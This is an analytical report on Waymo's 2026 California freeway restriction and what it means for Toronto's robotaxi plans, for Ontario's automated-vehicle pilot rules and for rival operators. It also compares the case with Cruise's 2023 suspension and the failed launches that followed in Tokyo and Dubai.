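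The pilot ends on 13 October 2027 under Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 268/25* (2025). The government made that amendment on 27 November 2025, about a month before the pilot's original ten years were up. A separate pilot for automated trucks, however, can run until August 2035 under Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 161/25* (2025). The short extension for cars could mean that the ministry is preparing permanent rules, or only that it wanted more time to decide.

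If the regulation lapsed, both the ban on automated vehicles and the exception for approved tests would end. Ontario is very unlikely to let that happen, so it will have to extend or replace the pilot within about ten months. EconoTimes notes that Waymo has not specified which rules would govern a commercial service after the pilot.

| Stage | What Waymo needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with a driver | Approval to join the pilot, which it has | Registrar |
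| Driverless tests on city streets | A new application, a safety declaration, acceptance of liability, and a plan for police and roadworks | Registrar |
| Driverless tests on provincial highways | The same, plus advance approval for the highway | Registrar and ministry |
| Paid driverless rides in 2028 | Provincial rules that do not exist yet, and probably a city licence | Province and city |

The lack of rules allowing paid driverless rides in Toronto is a bigger obstacle to a 2028 launch than the freeway pause. Waymo could meet all of the California DMV's requirements and still have no legal basis for selling those rides.

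### What the city can decide

Toronto has no by-laws specifically about automated vehicles. A company planning driverless tests must tell the city where and when they will happen and share its plan for dealing with police and roadworks. Unlike Transport for London, the city has no formal power to grant or refuse consent.

The city's opposition carries little weight at the testing stage, as a 2025 trial showed. CP24's *Could self-driving rideshare vehicles be coming to Toronto?* (2026) reports that the province accepted Magna International, a Canadian car-parts manufacturer, into the pilot over the city's objections. City officials then observed frequent abrupt stops, according to blogTO (2025), and the trial ended within a few months. It is unclear whether the city's objections contributed to its ending.

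The city has more influence over a paid service, because it licenses ride-hailing companies such as Uber. McGrath suggests that Toronto could cap the number of driverless cars in the busiest part of the city at the busiest times, or charge them a fee that would be a congestion charge "in all but name". The existing licensing rules are written for cars with human drivers, whom the city also licenses, so the council would probably have to amend them to cover a driverless service.

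The province can overrule all of this. Ontario's cities have only the powers that provincial law gives them, and Premier Doug Ford's government has used its authority over Toronto's streets before. McGrath cites bike lanes and speed limit enforcement, and notes that the province persuaded the Court of Appeal that removing bike lanes was within its powers. The province could cancel a cap on Waymo's cars at least as easily.

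Mayor Olivia Chow has so far based her position on jobs. In April 2026 her office told CP24 that she would not support Waymo "if it costs jobs", drives down other workers' wages or adds to precarious work. Waymo would be unlikely to meet those conditions if its robotaxis took trips from taxis with drivers. Waymo and Element promise hundreds of jobs in maintenance, customer service and test driving, but they have not published a hiring timetable.

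### The arguments of October and early November

McGrath published his case for early rules on 20 October, near the end of Toronto's election campaign and three weeks before the freeway restriction. He begins with congestion, arguing that "more cars" is not the answer to any problem facing Toronto, whether software or people drive them. He accepts that the city probably cannot keep Waymo out, because the province favours automated vehicles, and says it should concentrate on managing the effects.

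McGrath bases his argument for speed on the history of companies like Uber. They start small and attract loyal users, and by the time a government considers regulating them, they can mobilise those users against it. He concludes that Toronto should start work soon after the election. His argument about timing is persuasive, because there are no passengers yet to object to a cap. He admits that the cap would restrict rides when people most want them.

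He also expects other drivers to hate sharing the road with Waymo's cars because they are so cautious, and suspects that angry motorists with access to the premier may threaten the company more than the city council does. In the November incidents, however, the cars were not cautious enough. Capping the number of cars would not correct their software.

In October, the industry argued its case on safety and jobs. Zeeshan Qadri, president of AUVSI Maple Canada, a trade association for uncrewed vehicles, told Vorano that wherever Waymo had launched, "it reduced the rate of accidents in that city". His claim goes further than Waymo's published comparison, which covers crashes involving its own cars. A fleet that makes up a tiny share of traffic could have an excellent record without noticeably changing a city's crash total. Build Canada's Toronto chapter, which wants the city to adopt self-driving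 cars early, welcomed the announcement, and the lobby group Chamber of Progress cited economic benefits.

On the day of the announcement, Technologists for Democracy, a group of tech workers and advocates, asked governments to pause the rollout and consult residents. Nichols summarises its concerns as privacy, control of Canadian data, lost work and congestion. MobileSyrup reported that residents who saw the cars in early November raised safety concerns.

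*Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Liaison Strategies poll in which Torontonians said they would let Waymo test in the city, but only with a human driver behind the wheel. The article appeared around midday on 17 November, a few hours before news of the freeway pause reached Toronto, so the poll does not measure reactions to the pause, though some respondents may have seen the clip from Interstate 280. The preference for a human driver matches the first phase of Waymo's plan but conflicts with the service planned for 2028.

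### Canadian coverage after 17 November

Canadian media reported the pause as American news. The Toronto outlet CityNews ran the same Associated Press story as ABC News and added nothing about Waymo's plans for the city. On 18 November, MobileSyrup's *Waymo pulls cars off U.S. highways following California ban* (2026) reported that Waymo was taking its cars off all US freeways. That is slightly too broad, since test cars with specialists at the wheel stayed on the freeways, and those are most like the cars now in Toronto.

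Ontario's transport ministry, Chow, Element and Waymo's Canadian supporters are not known to have responded publicly to the pause. The new city council had barely begun work, as its first meeting was due on 18 November (Elliott, 2026, *Robotaxi and data centre lobbying set the stage for Council's next term*). Elliott's newsletter also lists Waymo among those lobbying City Hall during the election month, so the company was evidently taking the council seriously before the freeway pause.

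### From downtown to Pearson airport

Pearson, Toronto's main airport, is roughly 25 kilometres from Union Station in the city centre. A taxi normally takes the Gardiner Expressway west along the lake and then Highway 427 north. At an average of 60 kilometres an hour, the trip takes 25 minutes. A car that kept to streets such as Lake Shore Boulevard and Dixon Road might average 25 kilometres an hour and take an hour. The difference could be smaller in the evening rush. At 30 kilometres an hour on the freeways and 20 on the streets, the trip would take 50 minutes by freeway and 75 by street. All these speeds are illustrative.

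Few people would take a slow robotaxi trip that avoids freeways from Union Station to the airport, because a direct train gets there in under half an hour. A family with suitcases in a neighbourhood far from the train might take one if the fare were low enough.

The freeway route also needs more permissions. Highway 427 is a provincial highway, so Waymo would need the ministry's approval before running driverless tests there. The Gardiner has long been a city road, though the province agreed in 2023 to take it over. Most of the airport is in Mississauga, a separate city that licenses ride services, and the airport authority controls pick-ups at the terminals. Waymo would have to deal with Mississauga and the airport authority even if it never used a freeway.

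The Gardiner would be a difficult road for a robotaxi with the fault that California found. From spring 2024, crews narrowed a stretch near downtown for about a year and a half, and drivers had to follow a temporary layout past people at work. A robotaxi that cannot reliably recognise such a layout should not drive there at speed. The ministry could reasonably let Waymo open on city streets and add the airport freeways later, as the company did in Phoenix.

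### Winter

Even if California lifted its restriction, Waymo would still have to show that its cars can drive in snow. According to Herger, Toronto will be the company's most northerly city so far. Vaughan (2026), in *Self-Driving Car Service, Waymo, has Eyes on Toronto*, points out that snow and road salt could affect the sensors. Snow also hides lane markings, which makes the cones and signs that mark a closure more important.

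Waymo says on its Canadian page that it is building the sixth generation of its driving system to work across diverse weather. The first cars it is bringing to Toronto are Jaguars, which carry the fifth generation in the United States. If the same is true in Toronto, tests this winter will provide limited evidence about the sixth generation, the one meant to handle snow. The pilot is due to end before the following winter, so Waymo also needs the province to settle the rules in time for testing that winter.

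### What Ontario can ask for

Waymo has plenty of time to resolve the pause, since the earliest it could carry passengers in Toronto is more than a year away and the freeway halt that began in May lasted about two months. Even a much longer pause need not delay the mapping or the supervised tests. But if California's restriction were still in force when Waymo applied to run driverless cars in Ontario, the ministry would have an obvious reason to keep them off provincial highways.

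The November incidents give Ontario specific evidence to request, and the best time to ask for it is when Waymo applies for driverless testing. The Registrar may then demand any relevant information about the applicant, its vehicles and its tests, a power broad enough to cover events in California. Ontario could ask what caused the incursion near Burlingame, which software the cars were running, why the June remedy did not prevent it, and what Waymo has since submitted to the DMV. Waymo might object that some of this is confidential, but it would be in a weak position to refuse, because the ministry may ask for proof of the company's safety declaration and the Registrar can reject an application that leaves doubts about safety.

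The routine reports are less useful for this purpose once tests are under way. A participant must report collisions within ten days but, as under NHTSA's standing order, doesn't have to report incursions without a crash. The annual report covers unplanned disengagements, when the software hands over control or the driver takes it. That would include a specialist grabbing the wheel at a row of cones, but not cases where the car entered a closure and the specialist failed to react. The transport minister can obtain the missing information by requesting a report on any aspect of a company's testing in Ontario. If the minister made that request now, while every test car has someone on board, the ministry would have a full record of closures and police directions before it had to judge a driverless application.

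The ministry also has to decide how good such a record should be. Jerome Brideau, who leads a road safety team there, ended a presentation by asking whether automated vehicles should be as safe as human drivers, significantly safer or "nearly perfect". Ontario must write new rules before October 2027, and it could use them to set a separate standard for construction zones and require companies to report every incursion, even if no one was hurt.

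## Competing robotaxi operators

When Waymo took its robotaxis off freeways in November 2026, no American rival is known to have had a driverless freeway service that could replace it for long trips. Tesla and Zoox, its best-known competitors, run their driverless cars mainly on city streets. Passengers who wanted a fast trip to the airport mostly had to go back to human drivers, so other robotaxi companies did not necessarily gain the riders Waymo lost.

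The pause was still in force almost three weeks after Waymo announced it. *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 6 December, states that Waymo's cars were keeping to surface streets, with no date for a return to freeways.

### Where the rivals operate

Tesla has the widest reach of the rivals. Kothari reported on 19 November, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, that it was serving Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and the San Francisco Bay Area. Austin and Dallas have the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, and the other cities have Tesla's ordinary Model Y. In the Bay Area a driver supervises each car. Kothari implies that the cars in Texas and Florida run without a driver but does not confirm this for each city.

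The Cybercab could not use highways in September, according to *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026). Avoiding freeways rarely makes a trip seven times as long, so poor route planning may have contributed to that passenger's delay. It is unclear whether Tesla has since allowed the Cybercab on freeways.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a four-seat vehicle without driving controls, so nobody on board could take over. NHTSA cleared it for commercial use at the end of July, and within days Zoox announced paid rides in Las Vegas, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026) describes the company's first airport service, which began in September and runs between the Strip and the city's airport. The airport is close to the Strip,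 so a taxi can easily avoid freeways.

In San Francisco, Zoox's rides are free and passengers have to join a waiting list. *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* (Maxwell, 2026) reported on 7 December that the company had added eight neighbourhoods and that its service now ran from 7 am to 2 am.

Uber is preparing a service with Lucid, which makes the cars, and Nuro, which supplies the driving software. By late November the partners were testing without a driver in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Their plan in June was to open to passengers in the Bay Area before the end of 2026 and in Houston by mid-2027, according to *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (Gil, 2026). The Bay Area date looks hard to meet because driverless tests have only just begun.

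*100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026), an August newsletter from Road to Autonomy, which sells market intelligence on the industry, covers the smaller operators. May Mobility has launched services in Atlanta and in Arlington, Texas. WeRide, a Chinese company, is permitted to carry passengers in and around San Jose, but not the general public. Tensor has permission to test driverless cars in California. Avride has no driverless or passenger permit in the state.

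The table combines these reports. The smaller companies' permits are those of August and may have changed.

| Operator | US passenger service | Person on board | Freeways | California permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Eight cities in Texas and Florida; Bay Area | Driver in the Bay Area; apparently none elsewhere | Closed to the Cybercab in September; later position unclear | Ordinary charter permit; sources conflict on a DMV permit to test with a driver |
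| Zoox | Las Vegas (paid); San Francisco (free) | None | No known service | DMV driverless testing; free passenger pilot |
| Uber, Lucid and Nuro | Not yet open to the public | None in the current tests | None; permit limited to 45 mph | DMV driverless testing; free pilot with a driver |
| WeRide | San Jose area, closed to the general public | Permit allows rides with or without a driver | No known service | DMV driverless testing; free passenger pilot |
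| May Mobility | Atlanta; Arlington, Texas | Unclear | No known service | DMV testing with a driver |

### Who may charge for a driverless ride in California

A robotaxi company in California needs the DMV's permission to drive and a separate permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. In its August approval of Waymo's larger service area, the CPUC (2026) distinguishes companies that may charge fares from pilot-programme companies, which must carry passengers free. Zoox is in the pilot programme. Its permit, the CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2025), covers rides with or without a driver and expires on 21 December 2027.

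Waymo was the only company running a paid robotaxi service in California in August, as Road to Autonomy's title suggests. If that was still true in November, Californians could not respond to the pause by switching to another paid driverless service. Zoox could offer free driverless rides to people on its list, and Tesla could offer paid rides with a driver.

Sources conflict on whether Tesla has a permit to test autonomous vehicles in California. The newsletter Road to Autonomy reports that the company has no DMV testing permit and carries Bay Area passengers under the kind of licence a limousine company holds. But the March 2025 version of the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* lists Tesla among the companies allowed to test with a driver. Tesla may have since given up the permit, or the newsletter may be wrong. Neither source reports that Tesla has permission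 to run driverless cars.

Tesla has done little to obtain that permission. It reported no test miles in California for a sixth year, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. The DMV's draft rules called for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver before a company could apply to test without one. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in 50 days. The mileage alone would hardly delay a company of Tesla's size, so Tesla appears to have chosen not to take part in the process.

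### Whether the order affects other companies

The freeway restriction applies only to Waymo because the DMV wrote it into the company's permits. It is unclear whether the agency has asked other operators for the same evidence on construction zones and emergency vehicles.

The DMV's April rules apply to every manufacturer, and a company that wants to add freeways to its deployment permit must submit an updated safety case. After Burlingame, officials would have good reason to check whether that document covers lane closures and traffic breaks. Rivals could therefore face much the same questions as Waymo without any new order, but only when they apply to use freeways.

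Nuro's driverless testing permit covers only two counties and speeds up to 45 miles an hour, well below normal freeway traffic. Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads* (2026) gives Uber's target as 100,000 driverless vehicles in the United States, up to 35,000 of them with Nuro's system. A fleet of that size would eventually need freeways, so Uber and Nuro have a strong interest in what the DMV accepts from Waymo.

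Self-driving truck companies may have even more at stake. The April rules opened California's roads to self-driving vehicles above 10,001 pounds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A demanding test for construction zones could hold up a long-distance truck company's whole business, while a taxi company can still earn money on city streets as it improves its freeway software.

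### Reactions since 17 November

It is unclear whether Tesla, Zoox, Uber or Lyft has commented publicly on the pause. They continued to expand, but under plans made before it. Tesla brought the Cybercab to Dallas two days after Waymo's announcement, which is too little time to prepare a launch. Nuro had expected to begin driverless tests before the end of the year ever since it received its permit. Zoox had already extended its San Francisco service area once, in March.

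Uber is both a partner and a rival of Waymo, which opened its Austin service through Uber's app in March 2025. If that arrangement still holds, Uber can keep customers whose trips require a freeway by sending them human drivers, as GO could in Tokyo. Lyft has less at stake because its 2025 agreement with Waymo was for Nashville, where Waymo offered no freeway rides before the pause.

The pause also helps Uber campaign for laws favouring networks that mix robotaxis and human drivers. Waymo opposes Uber's campaign. Road to Autonomy reports that Waymo doubled its federal lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2026, to more than $1 million. Uber can now point out that a mixed network still serves the trips Waymo has suspended. But this argument also implies that robotaxis are not ready to work alone, which weakens the case for Uber's own plan to deploy 100,000 of them.

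No reliable source ties a move in the shares of Uber, Lyft, Tesla or Amazon to the pause. Technology shares fell broadly that month, so a small effect would be hard to detect. Waymo's own shares are not publicly traded. Investors valued the company at $126 billion in a February funding round, and the price of its next round would be a more direct sign of their reaction.

According to Faisal, the Journal reported that recent setbacks had hurt Waymo's reputation among riders and on Wall Street. These included the freeway ban, a federal inquiry into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, and a stalled launch in Washington, D.C. Faisal cites no poll and names no investor, so this summary is weak evidence about the effect of the pause itself.

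### Riders, partners and time

Many people expect rivals to benefit when the market leader has a setback, as Waymo benefited after Cruise's suspension in 2023. A rival could now gain riders who find Waymo's trips too slow without freeways, partners who no longer want to depend on Waymo, and time to catch up.

Few riders were likely to switch to another robotaxi. Waymo paused freeway trips in five markets, and Tesla operates in three of them: the Bay Area, Austin and Miami. In Austin, a Cybercab that avoids highways would be as slow as a Waymo. Tesla's Bay Area cars are better placed to win customers from Waymo because they have human drivers supervising them and a permit to serve San Francisco's airport.

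Most of Waymo's passengers may not have noticed the pause. The average paid trip in California was 3.9 miles in June, according to Road to Autonomy, and few trips of that length need a freeway. But June fell within Waymo's earlier freeway halt, and passengers with long trips may already have left, lowering the average.

Waymo nevertheless completed 315,000 paid trips a week in California that month, up from roughly 122,000 at the end of 2024. Road to Autonomy expected the company's monthly trips in the state to rise from about 1.4 million to more than 2 million by early 2027 "with freeways restored", a condition that no longer holds. If Waymo falls short of that forecast, the shortfall will be the best available estimate of how many trips it lost to the pause. Many of those trips may have gone to human drivers, buses or private cars rather than to other robotaxi operators.

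Zoox has put its vehicles on Uber's app in Las Vegas. Nothing connects this to the pause, and Waymo had no freeway service there. A company choosing robotaxi suppliers now might see the pause as a reason not to rely on just one, but no such decision has become public.

Time may matter more to Tesla, which recently passed Waymo in the number of robotaxis registered in Texas. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, reports that the state recorded 285 of them on 26 November alone. Riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107, or 47 percent. More may be in service, since riders can't have noted every car, but a registered car doesn't necessarily carry passengers. Tesla must also have begun building the cars registered on 26 November well before it could react to Waymo's announcement.

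Waymo's lead in driving experience is far larger than its lead in fleet size. In September, Tesla had driven about one million miles without supervision and was some 200 million miles behind Waymo, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. The pause barely affects that gap, since more than 4,000 Waymo taxis still add miles on city streets every day. Waymo is missing only driverless freeway experience, which a rival that avoids freeways does not gain either.

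### Stricter rules and lost trust

The opposing view is that the pause will hurt every operator, because regulators who have seen Waymo's cars enter closures will demand proof that other companies' cars won't do the same, and passengers will distrust robotaxis regardless of brand.

Regulators had reasons to question other companies before November. In July, Zoox recalled its entire fleet after one vehicle drove into a smoke-covered fire scene. The vehicle braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and an employee guided it out remotely. Maxwell writes that the recall report attributed the incident to software that could fail to detect heavy smoke. Zoox's fault was different from Waymo's, but in both cases a car drove into a place that emergency or construction crews needed to keep clear. NHTSA also warned the whole industry about emergency crews in July, so the demand for better evidence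 predated the freeway restriction.

Washington, D.C. may be an example of damage to the whole industry. In November its council split 3–3 on a proposal for driverless testing permits, which would have been open to companies other than Waymo. The deadlock stalled Waymo's launch there, and its rivals have no way to test driverless cars there either. However, Faisal does not give the day of the vote or connect it to the freeway ban. Disputes about jobs and traffic have blocked similar proposals elsewhere, so the result may have had little to do with California.

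Other evidence suggests the opposite. The DMV's finding did not stop Nuro from running driverless cars on Bay Area streets in November or Zoox from expanding in December. Tesla was able to begin using Cybercabs in Dallas. Nevada had approved paid driverless services by Tesla, Waymo and an Uber subsidiary in the county that includes Las Vegas in August, and it is not known to have withdrawn any of those permits. However, these services run on city streets, so they do not show how regulators will respond when one of the companies asks to use a freeway.

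Evidence on public trust is even thinner, because no poll taken after 17 November is available. Press coverage has mostly treated the failure as Waymo's own. Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), for example, contrasts the company's safety figures with the DMV's finding. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) took a broader view, reporting on 30 November that experts wondered why the roads expected to be easiest for autonomous vehicles now seem the hardest.

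Freeways have no crossings, oncoming traffic or, normally, pedestrians, but their high speeds make late reactions more dangerous for any company's cars. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 190 feet in two seconds, so it covers that distance before reacting if its software recognises a closure two seconds late. If the DMV attributes the November events mainly to the difficulty of driving at these speeds, it will probably ask every freeway applicant for similar tests. If it attributes them to a particular flaw in Waymo's software, rivals are less likely to face such tests.

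Waymo's case could even make the process easier for other operators. Waymo is now finding out what satisfies the DMV, and rivals could use that knowledge to prepare their own applications. But if Waymo's evidence stays confidential, they may learn only that Waymo passed.

### No freeway service is not a good freeway record

Zoox and the Cybercab have no publicly known freeway work-zone incursions. This is very weak evidence of safety, because a company that stays on city streets encounters no freeway closures and so has no incursion rate to compare with Waymo's. Waymo's 16 cases in the spring and at Burlingame came from freeway driving, with thousands of cars and several months of service.

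Tesla has gained much of its freeway experience with a person in the driver's seat. In 2025 it offered freeway trips in Austin with an employee in that seat, and its customers have driven very long distances on freeways using its driver-assistance software. That experience is useful for training, but it is weaker evidence of how the software would behave alone, because an attentive driver who sees a row of cones takes over before there is an incident to report. To use it as such evidence, Tesla would have to show how often drivers took over.

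City driving is relevant because streets also have closures and police. A rival with a well-documented record of handling both would have a better case for freeway permission. Neither Zoox nor Tesla is known to have published such a record.

### Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai abroad

China's three main robotaxi exporters have little prospect of replacing Waymo in America. A federal rule adopted in January 2025 bars the sale of new cars with Chinese-controlled automated driving software, starting with model year 2027, and WeRide cannot charge fares under its San Jose permit. The three companies compete with Waymo mainly in other countries, often through Uber's app.

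In August 2026, Uber and Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi business, opened a paid service in Dubai with no one supervising from inside the car, according to Road to Autonomy. WeRide has run driverless taxis commercially in Abu Dhabi since November 2025. Pony.ai operates supervised cars in limited parts of Zagreb, Croatia, with Uber and the local company Verne.

By August, Dubai's robotaxis had together driven more than 4 million kilometres but completed only 7,613 passenger trips. That is over 500 kilometres per trip, so nearly all of the distance must have been testing. The tests may have produced plenty of evidence about roadworks, but the passenger figures alone are almost no use for estimating how often a car enters a closure.

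It is unclear whether Baidu, WeRide or Pony.ai runs driverless cars on freeways in any of these places. This matters most in the Gulf, where fast multi-lane roads run through city centers and a taxi that avoids them can serve only a few districts well. In Singapore, by contrast, WeRide agreed in 2025 to work with the ride-hailing company Grab in Punggol, a residential district where local trips rarely require an expressway, so a ban like California's would have little effect on its service there.

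No regulator or competitor in Europe, the Gulf or Asia is known to have cited the pause. Officials could take it into account without saying so, and a Chinese company might avoid the subject because raising it could lead customers and regulators to question how its own cars handle roadworks.

London is the most likely place for a Chinese company to benefit directly. Baidu, Waymo and Wayve are the three prospective operators there, and in August Road to Autonomy advised its readers to watch which companies obtained the British permits. If Waymo has to spend months explaining what happened near Burlingame, Baidu could become first in line for a permit and the first to face the Vehicle Certification Agency's questions about roadworks and police. British officials would find Baidu's record in China and Dubai harder to check than Waymo's in California, where recall reports and DMV findings are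 public.

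## The Cruise suspension of 2023 and its effects abroad

Three years before the freeway pause, a California DMV order against the robotaxi company Cruise led it to stop running its driverless cars throughout the United States. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, which was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. Cruise also planned to launch in Tokyo and Dubai, but it never carried a paying passenger in either city. The order was only one of the reasons those launches failed, so the case is a weaker warning for Waymo's plans abroad than it appears.

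### The crash and what Cruise disclosed

At about 9.30 pm on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over, driving about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour with the woman underneath it. The software had failed to distinguish this collision from a minor scrape, after which pulling out of traffic is sensible.

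Cruise met officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown officials the complete video several times.

A review that Cruise and GM commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel partly reconciles the accounts. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video at its briefings, according to Cruise's own report of the findings. Poor connections sometimes interrupted the playback, according to Fortune (2024), and Cruise's staff never said aloud that the car had dragged the woman. The evidence did not establish that they meant to deceive regulators.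 Even so, the lawyers called the suspension the result of a "self-inflicted wound", according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

The finding on intent deserves some caution because Cruise and GM paid for the review. Smart Cities Dive reported that the US Justice Department was also investigating. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report with NHTSA about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

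### The suspension and the national pause

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public driverless service and for driverless testing. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds: the cars were not safe for public operation, safety required an immediate suspension of testing, Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and an act or omission by the company had made its testing an unreasonable risk. The omission, according to the suspension order, was Cruise's failure to disclose the car's second movement.

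The suspension had no end date. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, as Waymo has on freeways.

Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere, also stopping its service in Phoenix, Austin and Houston, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Suspends Self-Driving Taxis Across US*. The company said it wanted to rebuild public trust. On 14 November, Cruise (2023) announced that it would also stop supervised and manual driving in the United States, which the DMV had not required. This affected about 70 vehicles.

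Cruise also recalled the software in 950 cars. It estimated that, without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

### The Tokyo plan

On 19 October 2023, five days before the suspension, Honda, GM and Cruise announced that they would start a driverless service in central Tokyo in early 2026 (Honda, 2023). They planned to set up a joint company in the first half of 2024, and to start the service with dozens of cars and expand to 500. The service would use the Cruise Origin, a six-seat vehicle with no steering wheel or driver's seat.

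Honda's chief executive, Toshihiro Mibe, repeated the early-2026 date in a speech on 25 October, the day after the DMV's order. Honda's summary of the speech does not mention the suspension (Honda, 2023). Cruise and Honda continued supervised tests in Utsunomiya, a city north of Tokyo, after Cruise had taken its cars off American roads. *Cruise testing continues in Japan, Dubai, even as vehicles parked in US* (Bensinger, 2023) reported that the cars abroad were identical to the American ones. A Cruise spokesman replied "That's the decision we made" when asked why they were safe enough for Japan and Dubai.

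On 22 November, Cruise's new president told staff that the company would relaunch in one city and use only the Chevrolet Bolt, a car with ordinary controls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). Cruise had planned to enter more than a dozen new cities in 2024. Within a month of the order, the Tokyo plan had therefore lost its intended vehicle, at least for the time being, though Honda had not cancelled anything.

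GM delayed the Origin indefinitely in July 2024. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, said this was because the Bolt would cost much less per car and the Origin's unusual design created regulatory uncertainty (quoted in Automotive Dive). The regulatory problem predated the crash, as GM had asked NHTSA in 2022 for permission to deploy the vehicle (Shepardson, 2024, *GM slams brakes on self-driving vehicle without steering wheel*).

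On 10 December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work. Honda first said it would reassess the Japanese service, but that same week it confirmed that it was leaving the partnership, according to Just Auto's *Honda to pull out of robotaxi partnership with GM*. Honda also planned to sell its stake in Cruise to GM. It could hardly have continued alone, because Cruise made all the improvements to the driving system, as an employee explains in Honda's *Autonomous Taxi Service in Tokyo in Early 2026* (2024).

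### The Dubai plan

Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) had chosen Cruise in April 2021, and the city was to be the company's first market outside the United States. The RTA issued its first permit for autonomous tests ten days after the San Francisco crash, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA and Cruise begin supervised autonomous testing on Dubai roads*. Cruise started with five cars, each with a safety driver.

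The suspension did not noticeably reduce the Dubai government's enthusiasm. In December 2023, about seven weeks after the DMV's order, Dubai's crown prince took a publicised ride in a Cruise car. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed goes on first test ride of Cruise* says the RTA still intended to let selected members of the public sign up for rides.

It is unclear exactly when or why Dubai's agreement with Cruise ended, but Cruise had no service to provide once GM stopped funding robotaxis. In April 2025 the RTA signed agreements with Baidu's Apollo Go and, within a week, with Uber and WeRide. Middle East AI News' *RTA, Uber & WeRide partner to create Dubai robotaxi services* took these agreements as a sign that the RTA now wanted several suppliers.

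Apollo Go and WeRide began commercial service in Dubai in March 2026, partly in Jumeirah, where Cruise had tested. In August the fleet had 48 active vehicles and completed around 50 trips a day, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai accelerates autonomous mobility as Robotaxi hits 4 m km, 97% satisfaction*. That is about one trip a day per active car, so Cruise's successors still do little business in Dubai.

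### How much the suspension explains

GM (2024) attributed its withdrawal to growing competition and to the time and money needed to expand the business, and did not mention the suspension. Barra told analysts that robotaxis were not GM's "core business", according to The Star's *GM abandons robotaxi operations derailed by accident* (2024). Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts Cruise's operating losses since 2016 at more than $10 billion, against revenue of less than $500 million. GM expected the restructuring to save over $1 billion a year.

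But the competition was partly a result of the suspension. In August 2023 California had allowed both Cruise and Waymo to expand in San Francisco. By December 2024 Waymo was the only company running paid driverless taxis in the United States, while Cruise was back to supervised driving in Phoenix, according to Sowetan's *GM's Cruise exit underscores challenges of scaling robotaxis* (2024). Cruise had lost more than a year, and GM would have had to pay for it to catch up.

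The suspension stopped the driverless service in California, prompted the national pause and led Cruise to shrink its plans. GM then closed the service instead of resuming it because it judged the costs too high. An employee told Reuters that it had been "business as usual" and that staff were working on getting cars back on the road, so they had not given up on satisfying regulators.

Cruise's planned early-2026 launch in Tokyo might have been delayed even without the crash, because the Origin was expensive and had no clear route to approval in the United States. In Dubai, the Bolt was already on the road and the government was keen on the service, so GM's decision to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis probably mattered more there than the California DMV's suspension.

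### Competitors and California's rules

The DMV did not extend the suspension to other companies, and Waymo continued to expand. Investors valued it at $45 billion in October 2024 and at nearly three times that by February 2026. Waymo also announced tests in Tokyo about a week after GM's decision. The announcement came too soon to have been a response, but it gave Tokyo a new American candidate.

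California has since changed how the DMV can act against an operator. The provisions the DMV cited against Cruise allowed only suspension or revocation, while the April 2026 rules allow partial restriction. Cruise also had 60 days to request a hearing, compared with five for Waymo. The Cruise case may have encouraged these changes, but that is a guess.

This makes it harder to compare how severely the DMV treated the two companies. Even so, the misrepresentation alleged against Cruise would have made a partial restriction hard to justify in 2023, because a regulator that doubts a company's account of one crash also has reason to doubt what it says about how its cars behave on every other road.

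### Cruise and Waymo compared

| Point | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | A pedestrian, under a moving car | None reported |
| Dispute over disclosure | DMV alleged misrepresentation | None known |
| Pattern of failure | One crash | 16 work-zone cases, three of them after a recall |
| DMV's measure | Suspended both driverless permits | Barred driverless cars from freeways |
| Company's own halt | All driverless cars, then supervised US driving | Freeway rides outside California |
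| Surviving driverless service | None | More than half a million trips a week |
| Tests abroad | Continued under supervision | No known interruption |
| Parent company | GM stopped funding after 14 months | Alphabet has announced no withdrawal |

Cruise's experience suggests that Waymo's supervised tests abroad will continue. The authorities in Japan and Dubai apparently let Cruise keep testing after an injury and an allegation of dishonesty, so those in London, Tokyo and Toronto have less reason to stop Waymo's tests over an order narrower than the one Cruise faced. However, British and Canadian officials may be stricter than Dubai's.

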